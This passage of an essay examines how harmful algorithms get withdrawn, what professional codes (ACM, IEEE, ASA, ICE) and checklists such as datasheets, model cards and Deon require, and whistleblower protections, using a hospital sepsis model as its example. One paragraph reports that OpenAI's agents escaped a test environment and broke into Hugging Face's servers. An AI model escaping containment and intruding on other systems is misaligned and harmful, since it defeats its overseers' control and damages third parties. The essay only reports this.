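An organisation can also stop using a harmful system without waiting for a court. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson and colleagues examined 40 systems that critics wanted ended, of which 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. They found cases through earlier research, conversations with experts, three databases of AI incidents and web searches, including extra searches outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered different uses and had enough public records for a timeline, and stopped adding them when new ones revealed no new themes.

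Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, often after publicity. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment when it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story that had prompted questions from a US senator. Independent audits also helped. Several organisations cited one, Gender Shades, when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. Complaints that owners settled privately were less likely to lead to a withdrawal.

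Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that institutions used on people who might not know about them. Users of a chatbot can see a bad answer and post it online, but a family can't easily share a risk score that only a social worker sees. A chatbot was also easier to switch off than a system that other work depended on. When courts struck down formulas for allocating home care, officials urgently needed another way to assess people. The researchers therefore recommend planning and budgeting for a replacement before a system goes live.

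Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop using a system, but this took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Laws that banned a particular use worked faster.

The study probably overstates the power of publicity, because a system its owner quietly dropped would leave few public records and was unlikely to be among the 40. Few owners explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues suspect some had other motives, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. The study is more useful for learning how campaigns succeeded than for estimating how often they do.

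Withdrawal also did little for the people already harmed. In most cases the owners did not reconsider the system's past decisions or pay compensation. After an algorithm in Arkansas severely cut disabled people's hours of home care, the state paid $460,000 to three of them, but hundreds of others received nothing, and the organisation that developed the algorithm did not have to contribute. Suppliers could also keep selling the same product elsewhere. After Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica.

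## What do professional codes require?

Courts and regulators mostly deal with organisations, but professional codes apply to individuals, including data scientists who are unlikely to be sued. The best-known code in computing is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018). ACM adopted this version in June 2018, the first revision since 1992, and it still appears to be current. ACM had nearly 100,000 members that year and expected all of them to follow the code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

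### The ACM Code and the three faults

Under Principle 2.5, ACM expects professionals to evaluate systems thoroughly and objectively, and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often as it changes in use, or not deploy it. They must also report any issue that might lead to a major risk. A hospital team that switched on sepsis alerts and never counted how many were right would fall short of this standard.

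Under principle 2.6, professionals should work only within their competence, and they must tell the employer or client if they lack expertise the work needs. They should also judge whether the assignment is feasible and advisable. A developer whose client wants software that recognises criminals by their faces could object that the assignment is not feasible, because no system can do that. The developer's own ethical judgement should be the final guide to whether to take part.

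Principle 1.4, on fairness, covers unrepresentative training data only indirectly, by stating that a failure to design for inclusiveness may count as unfair discrimination. A face recognition developer would have to infer from this that they should check how many darker-skinned women are in the photo collection. The principle is clearer about appeals, and requires even a careful decision process to give people some way to seek redress. Michigan's unemployment agency barely provided one when it sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used.

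No principle in ACM's code deals specifically with wrong targets. The introduction to the printed edition comes close, with the example of a reading app that can enlarge text for people with poor sight but gives the instructions in tiny type. The app meets its technical requirement but doesn't serve its intended users. Under Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, professionals should consider everyone a decision might affect, which could lead a team to notice such a problem.

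Under Principle 1.2, the people responsible for unintended harm should also undo or reduce it as far as possible. The owner of a faulty fraud model would therefore have to reopen past decisions as well as switch the model off. The owners of withdrawn systems rarely did this. Anyone who sees signs of a risk should report it, and if leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". ACM adds that careless reports can also do harm, so professionals should first assess the situation carefully.

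Under principle 3.7, duties grow with a system's reach. When a system becomes part of the infrastructure of society, the leaders responsible for it should ensure fair access and continually monitor how people use it. Software that ranks millions of patients would surely count as part of that infrastructure. If no suitable standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to ensure that one is developed.

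Most of this guidance uses "should". *ACM Code of Ethics*, the Communications of the ACM article that presented the third draft, explains why. Two principles can conflict, and if both used "must", a person who made a justifiable choice between them would still violate the Code. That draft used "must" three times and "should" 76 times. The final version also uses "must" for reporting major risks and admitting a lack of expertise.

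### What the other codes add

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted its code in January 2019. It is almost a copy of ACM's, with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional". One difference is that ACM allows the use of personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while AAAI asks only that the use comply with the law, which is a lower standard where the law is weak. AAAI added nothing about training data or the limits of models, although its members specialize in both.

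The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is much shorter. IEEE members agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger people. They also agree to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", which would count against a seller who promised every hospital the accuracy that a model had achieved at one. Members who are not qualified for a task may take it on only if they fully disclose their limitations.

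The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) is the most useful code on data and methods. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys a model, whatever their job title. Under the guidelines, practitioners should explain where their data came from, what the data are fit for and any known biases. If a model will inform decisions repeatedly, practitioners should plan how to check its assumptions and performance over time, and what to do if it fails. They should also warn people about the limits of reusing a method in a different context.

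Practitioners should not compromise validity for expediency, even under pressure from their team. Some of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed made roughly this compromise when they accepted a target that measured the wrong thing, because the alternatives were expensive.

In a later statement on AI, the American Statistical Association (2024) names unrepresentative data as a source of unfairness. It also expects practitioners to be able to audit and justify the AI systems they use as well as those they build. That is difficult if a supplier keeps its model's details secret.

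### A hospital buys a warning model

Suppose a hospital has bought a model that warns of sepsis, and a manager asks Leila, a data scientist, to switch it on next Monday. The supplier lists an AUROC of 0.80 on its information sheet, but nobody has tested the model on the hospital's own patients.

| Code | What Leila should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ACM and AAAI | Evaluate the model thoroughly, explain its limits to those who need to know, and report signs of risk | Whether the supplier's own tests count as a thorough evaluation |
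| IEEE | Claim no more for the model than the data support, and promptly disclose any danger | Whether she has to look for dangers that nobody has noticed |
| American Statistical Association | Warn that the model may perform differently here, and plan checks on its performance over time | Whether the first check has to come before the first alert |

The duty to report danger does little for Leila's patients at this stage. Without a local test, she may have no signs of risk to report. The duties to evaluate the model and explain its limits matter more because they apply even when nobody has complained.

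All four codes support telling the manager that the supplier's figure may not hold at this hospital. None of them requires a test on local patients before the launch, sets a minimum accuracy, or gives Leila the authority to delay. They also don't explain how to weigh the risks of waiting. If the model is good, some patients whom an alert might have saved could die during the delay. ACM's general principle is that the public good comes first, but both Leila and her manager could claim to be following it.

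Leila could propose running the model silently for three months. If the hospital has 2,000 stays a month and 5% of them involve sepsis, the test would include about 300 cases, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about six percentage points. If the manager refuses and insists on Monday, Leila can put her objection in writing or take it to someone more senior. She can also refuse to do the work, a choice the ACM leaves to her conscience.

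### Expulsion without a licence

Breaking a professional computing code has limited consequences. Under the 1992 version of ACM's Code, the only penalty was expulsion. The 2018 revision allowed milder ones, which include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences and a temporary suspension under the ACM enforcement procedure. Expulsion is still the most severe penalty. If a member contests a finding, the case can go to ACM's governing Council, and three quarters of all Council members must agree before a penalty takes effect.

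ACM's complaints procedure applies only to members. People normally have to complain within 180 days of the alleged violation, but the faults in Epic's first sepsis model took years to come to light. ACM may also decline a case that is already under litigation or government investigation, so it could leave some of the most serious harms to courts and investigators. Because it keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, other practitioners learn little from them about how to apply the Code.

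Someone expelled from a professional body can continue working in machine learning, because nobody needs a licence to build or run a machine learning system. In contrast, a British doctor can no longer practise if a tribunal removes them from the medical register. Chartered engineers are somewhere in between. Most engineering work in Britain requires no licence, but employers and clients often want someone with chartered status, which an engineer can lose by breaking the rules.

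The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) revised its code in March 2026. When it announced the revision in April, it gave the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). The guidance states that accountability "cannot be delegated to technologies such as artificial intelligence". Members must understand the limitations of the AI tools whose results they interpret, disclose how much they use AI, and select data so as to prevent bias. Any use of AI must be in the public interest, proportionate to the risk, and clearly better than the alternatives. An engineer who ignores this guidance has probably broken a rule and could face disciplinary action.

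If Leila were a member of ICE, she would have to show that the warning model had clear benefits over the hospital's existing methods, which would be hard without testing it. But the code is for civil engineers who use AI in their own field, and few people who build hospital models belong to ICE. The code also sets no minimum standard of testing.

Other professions have updated their rules too. Ward (2026) explains in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that a standard on AI for chartered surveyors took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds regulated firms as well as individual members. A code that binds the firm makes it harder for a manager to overrule a careful employee. The American survey researchers' association, AAPOR (2026), proposed changes to its code in April, partly because of AI, and dropped its fixed five-year cycle of reviews.

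ACM's drafters, by contrast, turned down requests for rules on particular technologies such as AI when they revised the Code. They argued in Communications of the ACM that such rules follow from general principles, and that supporting documents are easier to change than a code. In one such document, ACM (2022) called for extensive impact assessments before anyone deploys an AI system. This statement is closer to what Leila needs, but it is a set of recommendations and has no complaints procedure of its own.

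### When the employer disagrees

ACM expects professionals to obey their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Even then, they should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before breaking it, and they must accept responsibility if they break it. They should also keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the Code. In that case they may disclose it to "appropriate authorities", a term ACM does not define.

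The American Statistical Association's guidelines are more cautious. Under them, practitioners should report alleged misconduct discreetly to the relevant institution and not question a person's reputation in public during an investigation. Both the Association and IEEE oppose retaliation against people who raise concerns, but neither can stop an employer from dismissing them. An employment contract is also unlikely to contain an exception for work that would breach the ACM Code.

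Protection therefore has to come from the law, which often covers only reports of illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Proposals for a federal law on AI whistleblowers were still before Congress in August 2026.

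California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. This protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with serious safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, and the employee can also sue for damages.

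SB 53 would not help Leila. She works for a hospital rather than an AI developer, and a model that misses sepsis harms patients one at a time, even if it harms many. She might be better protected in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers reports of a serious danger to even one person. California also has a separate law for hospital staff who report unsafe care.

ICE members must report a genuine concern to their employer or the relevant authority if whistleblowing law protects them, and they must support colleagues who report in good faith. This is fairer to the individual than ACM's approach, which is the same whether or not the law protects the person. The drawback is that ICE members have no duty to report where they lack that protection.

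### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had done.

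The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals, and how it said it, had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

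The public evidence does not show who is right. If the researchers passed on secrets that METR did not need, they may have broken ACM's principles on confidentiality and workplace rules. If they gave an invited investigator what it needed, they were following principle 2.5, which applies to anyone who evaluates a system. The answer depends on what they shared and what the policy said.

The law may not settle the matter either. SB 53 probably protects the three as safety researchers, but it covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. METR is none of these, so the law may not have protected disclosures that the researchers made only to METR. If they had also raised a qualifying danger inside the company and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them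 anyway.

Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as evidence that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on the researchers being right. OpenAI made the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty, and outsiders cannot check whether it acted fairly.

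### Are the codes too vague?

Some commenters on drafts of the ACM Code complained that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything. The drafters accepted that the term was broad, but they were writing for people all over the world. They thought it would be worse to list every society the Code might affect, or to focus on a few and leave out the rest. They also refused to define "harm" exactly, partly because values change and partly because they expect professionals to practise thinking about such terms.

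Another criticism is that codes mainly improve the image of those who adopt them. In an article on ACM's earlier code, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues note that professional associations have historically used codes to establish their status and to persuade the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Companies can benefit in the same way. When it announced the 2018 revision, ACM (2018) said that technology companies around the world had adopted the Code. A company risks little by adopting it, since ACM's complaints procedure covers only individual members.

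These criticisms are fair, but a vague code can still be useful to someone in Leila's position. It lets her present her objection as based on a professional standard rather than a personal worry, which her manager may find harder to dismiss. This works only if she already wants to object. Researchers have run an experiment to test whether reading the Code also changes what people decide.

*What is "Ethical AI"?* offers a stronger defence, arguing that people can develop and deploy AI ethically if they follow the codes of both computing and statistics. The two codes complement each other, because the ACM's has more on reporting risks and the statisticians' has more on data and validation. Together they would have ruled out much of what Rotterdam did, such as using a language code whose meaning nobody knew and never checking for bias itself.

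The codes would have been less help with the algorithm that predicted health costs instead of illness. Its developer could have described the data honestly, tested the model by race every year and planned for its failure without asking whether spending was the right thing to predict. None of these codes requires that question, though the statisticians' code comes closest by advising practitioners to find out what the people with a stake in a project hope to get from it.

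## What do checklists and documentation templates ask?

Some checklists and documentation templates cover whether a system predicts the right thing, which the professional codes leave out. A checklist is a list of questions or actions that a team must complete at set points in a project. A documentation template is a form with fixed headings that a developer fills in to help others judge a dataset or model. Both are more useful early in a project, because a team that notices a bad prediction target before training can choose another, while a team that notices it a week before launch must either defend a finished model or rebuild it.

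### Before anyone builds a model

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, start by asking whether to build the system at all. Predictive optimization is their name for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight that were widespread and affected important decisions. One was Optum's health cost algorithm, ImpactPro.

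A developer should be able to explain what the system should predict, how the prediction will inform a decision, and how that decision serves the decision maker's goals. The developer should also be able to say where suitable data will come from, whether the predictions will be equally accurate for everyone, and how much accuracy is enough. Wang and colleagues base these questions on seven shortcomings, which they believe better engineering can't easily fix.

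| Shortcoming | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | An accurate prediction does not show what would help | A student likely to drop out may be struggling, or may be about to move to another city |
| Target-construct mismatch | The target differs from what the decision maker cares about | Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data show who was arrested |
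| Distribution shift | The people in the training data differ from those the system judges | Some courts used a bail tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Limits to prediction | Nobody can predict the outcome accurately | A model with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 |
| Disparate performance | When base rates differ, no model can equalise every kind of error | COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants |
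| Lack of contestability | Explaining decisions and hearing appeals uses up the time the system was meant to save | Many students did not know that their college was scoring them |
| Goodhart's law | People change their behaviour to get a better score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect theirs |

The project's website has a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each shortcoming. Campaigners can use it to challenge a system and developers can use it to check their own, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. Wang and colleagues think a developer who lacks satisfactory answers should not go ahead. Critics usually have to show that a system does harm, but Wang and colleagues would make developers show that it doesn't. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate".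 In the abstract they published in 2024, they argue a little more mildly that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

The researchers checked eight systems for seven shortcomings, and in 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a similar product. They reasonably blame this mostly on companies' secrecy, but with such limited evidence, the seven shortcomings work better as a list of things to check than as proof that every such system fails.

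Some economists are more optimistic. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a good prediction. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. They estimated that passing over the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that the prediction would be wrong for about four in five of those patients and would not account for how much each one wanted the operation.

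But a hospital that is short of surgeons has to postpone somebody's operation, so it also matters whether another way of choosing would be better. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative has other serious harms. They suggest considering a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, or simple public categories, such as the age groups and occupations that decided who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. All four researchers have since co-written *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with Liu, Raji and others, on the gap between predicting and helping.

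*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) proposes a simpler way to start, in which the people planning a system imagine an oracle who can answer anything about the future and write down what they would ask it. Then they list the outcomes in their data and describe how these differ from the oracle's answers. A nurse running a care programme would probably ask who will get worse without her calls rather than who will cost the most. The paper leaves the exact wording of its other questions to later work with practitioners.

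Guerdan and colleagues found that teams often change the target halfway through a project. A team that has swapped one label for another needs to ask the question again about the new label.

### Describing the data

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. They also state whether it is complete or a sample, whether it identifies groups by attributes such as age or gender, and whether there are tasks it should not be used for. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to think about their answers, so they did not want software to fill in the form.

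To complete a datasheet, Rotterdam would have had to describe a language code whose meaning it did not know, and to state that its sample of welfare recipients included only 52 people under 27. But a datasheet only describes the data, so its readers would still have had to decide whether 52 people were enough.

### During the project

Deon is a free program that copies a checklist of 21 questions into a project's folder, next to the code. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* sets out the questions, which range from consent to what happens after launch. They include whether the team has tested the results for fairness across the groups affected, whether there is a way to turn the model off, and whether the team has discussed with its organisation how to respond if the results harm users.

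The idea came from O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists*, in which Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil argue that proposed oaths for data scientists had started a useful discussion, which the profession now had to connect to practice. Anyone who wants to add a question to Deon's standard list must cite a published case in which ignoring the issue led to concrete harm. This requirement keeps the list short and realistic. DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the existing questions with such cases. But Deon's designers deliberately leave out anything that is simply good statistical practice, which includes much of the work of choosing a sound label or testing a model at a new hospital.

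Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist, published in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). The checklist covers a product from the first idea to changes after launch. The team first considers whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI. At later stages, the team looks for possible harm to different groups and revises its plans, or records why it could not.

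In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) give a checklist the much smaller role of helping people who face a complicated project and don't know where to begin. In three-hour training sessions, small groups use it to spot problems in an invented system, such as a self-driving taxi that blocks an ambulance. They match each problem to one of seven requirements from a European Commission list, then choose remedies from a separate collection. Many participants want to adopt dozens of remedies, so the trainers set a limit, typically eight, and make each group defend its choices.

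Critics of checklists warn that teams may think they are finished once they have ticked every box, so Prégent and Grinbaum encourage the groups to discuss and debate the questions. They tried the training in eleven sessions with about 430 people, including engineers, students and members of research ethics committees, but did not measure how much anyone learned. They noticed that lawyers quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical reliability. A checklist can therefore produce quite different lists of problems depending on who uses it.

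### On release

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It states what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, what data the developer tested it on, and how it performed for different groups. Results should also cover combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women, because separate results for skin type and gender can hide a higher error rate where the two overlap, as Gender Shades showed.

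A good card for Epic's first sepsis model would have listed billing codes as the company's source for identifying past cases. A hospital that coded sepsis differently would then have had reason to distrust the AUROC on the information sheet. But the developer writes the card and can leave out whatever it considers unimportant.

### Testing and reporting

Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score* in 2017 for teams about to put a model into service. It consists of 28 tests in four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four totals:

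score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team with 5, 6, 6 and 0.5 points therefore scores 0.5. An average would be above 4 and would hide that the team barely monitors the model. One test is to check whether the measure the team uses in development rises and falls with the results it wants in real use. OpenAI's thumbs-up clicks might have failed that test if the company had first decided how to measure whether users were better off.

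In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and 18 other researchers published REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning. They must state which population their claims apply to, how they kept test data separate from training data, and why the model could legitimately use each input. Those last two requirements address the data leakage that had made models of civil war look better than they were.

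Medicine has separate lists for writing a study and for judging one. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a reporting guideline that lists what a paper on a prediction model should contain. Under one of its 27 items, researchers should explain why they chose the outcome that the model predicts and report whether they assessed it consistently across social and demographic groups.

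PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether a published model is trustworthy. They check, for example, whether the researchers defined the outcome the same way for everyone, and whether that definition included any of the model's inputs. They also judge whether the outcome matches the question they want answered.

The medical guidelines and REFORMS are the most up to date of these instruments. TRIPOD+AI replaced a 2015 version, and PROBAST+AI updated a 2019 tool. Model cards are used every day on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and large AI companies publish longer versions called system cards. Datasheets are still in use, though less uniformly. Deon is still available, and its instructions now cover software first released in 2024. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Deon* records that the alliance, which vets free software, approved the tool in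 May 2024. The ML Test Score and Madaio's checklist seem unchanged since they first appeared. An old checklist can still be useful. The European list behind Prégent and Grinbaum's training, for example, dates from 2020.

### The health cost algorithm, question by question

The table applies some of these questions to the algorithm that predicted spending to find sick patients. Most of the questions did not exist when its developer chose the target, so the table evaluates the questions rather than the developer. "Exposes" means that a team answering honestly, with evidence, would have found the problem.

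| Question | Effect on the cost label | Evidence an honest answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: does the target match what the decision maker cares about? | Exposes | Illness among Black and White patients with equal scores |
| *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*: what would you ask an oracle? | Exposes | An ideal target, written down before anyone looks at the available data |
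| TRIPOD+AI: why this outcome, and did you assess it consistently across groups? | Exposes | Spending on Black and White patients with the same illnesses |
| PROBAST+AI: does the outcome match the reader's question? | Exposes | The programme's stated purpose, set beside the label |
| ML Test Score: does the development measure track real results? | Depends on whether "results" means health or savings | Patients' health after a trial of the programme |
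| DrivenData's Deon: have we considered the effects of our metrics, and other metrics? | Depends on how hard the team looks | Which patients a model trained on another label would select |
| Model card: what is the model for, and how well does it do for each group? | Depends on whether a reader compares the two answers | Accuracy measured against the stated purpose |
| Datasheet: what is the label, and where did it come from? | Passes: spending, from insurance claims | A note on who gets less care than they need |
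| DrivenData's Deon: does the model rely on discriminatory variables or proxies for them? | Passes on a quick check: race was not an input | The effect of the label as well as the inputs |
| DrivenData's Deon: have we compared error rates across groups? | Passes: it predicted cost well for both | Errors measured against illness |
| REFORMS: could the model legitimately know each input? | Passes: it used the previous year's records | The date of each input |
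| Prégent and Grinbaum: does the dataset represent all relevant groups fairly? | Passes: it included many patients of both races | A comparison with the patients the hospital serves |

Only the questions about the purpose of the prediction expose the problem. The others miss it because they cover inputs, errors or the mix of patients and take the label for granted. Even the best questions would fail if the developer answered them carelessly. For example, the developer could have answered Wang and colleagues' question by saying that sick people cost more, which is true on average. As with any proxy, checking the label requires evidence from outside it.

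Wang and colleagues assessed ImpactPro for all seven shortcomings on their list. Besides criticizing its choice of target, they questioned its accuracy, because Optum's own paper reported an R² of 0.295, meaning the model accounted for about 30% of the variation in patients' costs. They also pointed out that patients had no way to challenge their scores, though their own doctors could review the cases of those with middling scores. Their evidence that the model had the wrong target was strong, but their evidence for most of the other shortcomings was weaker. For instance, they had no direct evidence that patients gamed the score, only that patients might have reason to.

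A different case would change the results. The datasheet's questions about the mix of people would do better with a photo collection of mostly lighter-skinned faces, where the label is usually correct. PROBAST+AI's question about inputs that form part of the outcome would have led a reader to ask why a sepsis model used antibiotic orders. One case can't show which instrument is best overall, and a team that could use only one would have to guess which fault was most likely.

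### A question or a required action

A busy team can answer yes to Deon's question about metrics after a minute's thought. An item that required the team to train the model on one other plausible label, and report how the top 3% of patients changes, would be harder to answer without doing the work. For the cost algorithm, switching the label to illness would have nearly doubled the share of Black patients in that group, and the team would have had to explain why cost was still the better choice.

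DrivenData chose questions because a general checklist can't give project-specific instructions, such as "remove variable X from your model". It also encourages teams to delete items that don't apply, which is sensible but lets a team remove an item it would fail. Instructions can also require the wrong test. If a checklist had required the developer to compare errors in predicted cost by race, the team would have passed and felt reassured.

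Instructions therefore suit checks that are nearly always worth making, such as comparing a proxy with an independent measure, while questions are better for matters of judgement, such as whether a system should exist. Some of Prégent and Grinbaum's remedies are easier to verify than others. An auditor could test whether people can pause, override or reverse automated decisions by trying it, but almost any company would claim that it "promotes a safety-first culture".

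### Who signs, and who can stop a launch

Dataset creators fill in their own datasheets, and developers write their own model cards. They know their work best, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. With PROBAST+AI, the judgement is made by an outside reader, who is more independent but sees only what the researchers published. Deon has no place for a signature, so a team can keep the file in its folder without anyone taking responsibility for the answers.

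The developer of the cost algorithm knew that the label was spending, and the hospital knew that it wanted to help sick patients. Either could have filled in its own part of a form correctly without noticing the mismatch. A better form would have the hospital write down the purpose and the developer write down the label, then require a named person from each to sign that the two match.

The instruments also differ in what happens after a bad answer. Wang and colleagues say it should stop the project. Madaio's checklist lets a team continue if it documents why it could not prevent a possible harm. A team can score zero on the ML Test Score and still launch, unless its managers have set a minimum. In Prégent and Grinbaum's training, participants may conclude that a company should abandon a system, but they have to give concrete reasons why none of the remedies would be enough. This puts the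 burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, which reverses Wang and colleagues' rule.

Their rule is safer when a system can take away someone's benefits or freedom, but it would be excessive for a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, an example Wang and colleagues treat as mostly harmless. As a compromise, an organisation could decide in advance which few answers block a launch, and let a named executive make exceptions in writing. For Leila's hospital, one of those answers might be the model's sensitivity on local patients. Her manager could still insist on launching on Monday, but would have to sign a statement acknowledging that nobody has measured it.

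## Do codes and checklists change what practitioners do?

Researchers have seldom run experiments to test whether codes and checklists change what people do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) report the most direct test in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer.

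The researchers divided the participants at random. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM Code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

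Participants who had seen the Code did not answer any dilemma significantly differently from those who had not, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, participants were asked whether they would write software to cheat a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code, 21 said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. On the Volkswagen dilemma, 43% of the professionals with the Code and 38% of those without it would have cheated. Because the groups were small, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 19 points either way, so the Code might have done anything from cutting cheating by 13 points to raising it by 24. The experiment could not have reliably detected a code that dissuaded one developer in eight, though such a code would be well worth having.

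The comparison was also narrow. Both groups had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the text of the Code added to that message. It recorded what people said they would do and could not test whether a code helps someone like Leila argue with her manager. McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several studies found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that keeping the Code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

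Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Real cases may teach people more than principles do, which would support DrivenData's practice of pairing each checklist question with a published failure. But the students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

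### Later experiments

I have to look beyond codes for most of the later evidence.

Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) is the closest thing to a test of a checklist-like document in machine learning. Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked with it. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The sample was tiny, and practitioners who notice a problem may still not delay a launch because of it.

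*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) followed five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics. The students showed more responsibility for their systems even though they had not chosen the method. This mildly supports making checklists compulsory at work, but students whose course requires a method may take it more seriously than employees with a deadline.

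A much larger experiment suggests that changing people's attitudes has limited effect. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers build models to predict people's mathematical ability, and randomly varied the data, incentives and guidance each engineer received. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. A code can influence bias from training data only if it leads somebody to find or pay for better data.

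### What practitioners report

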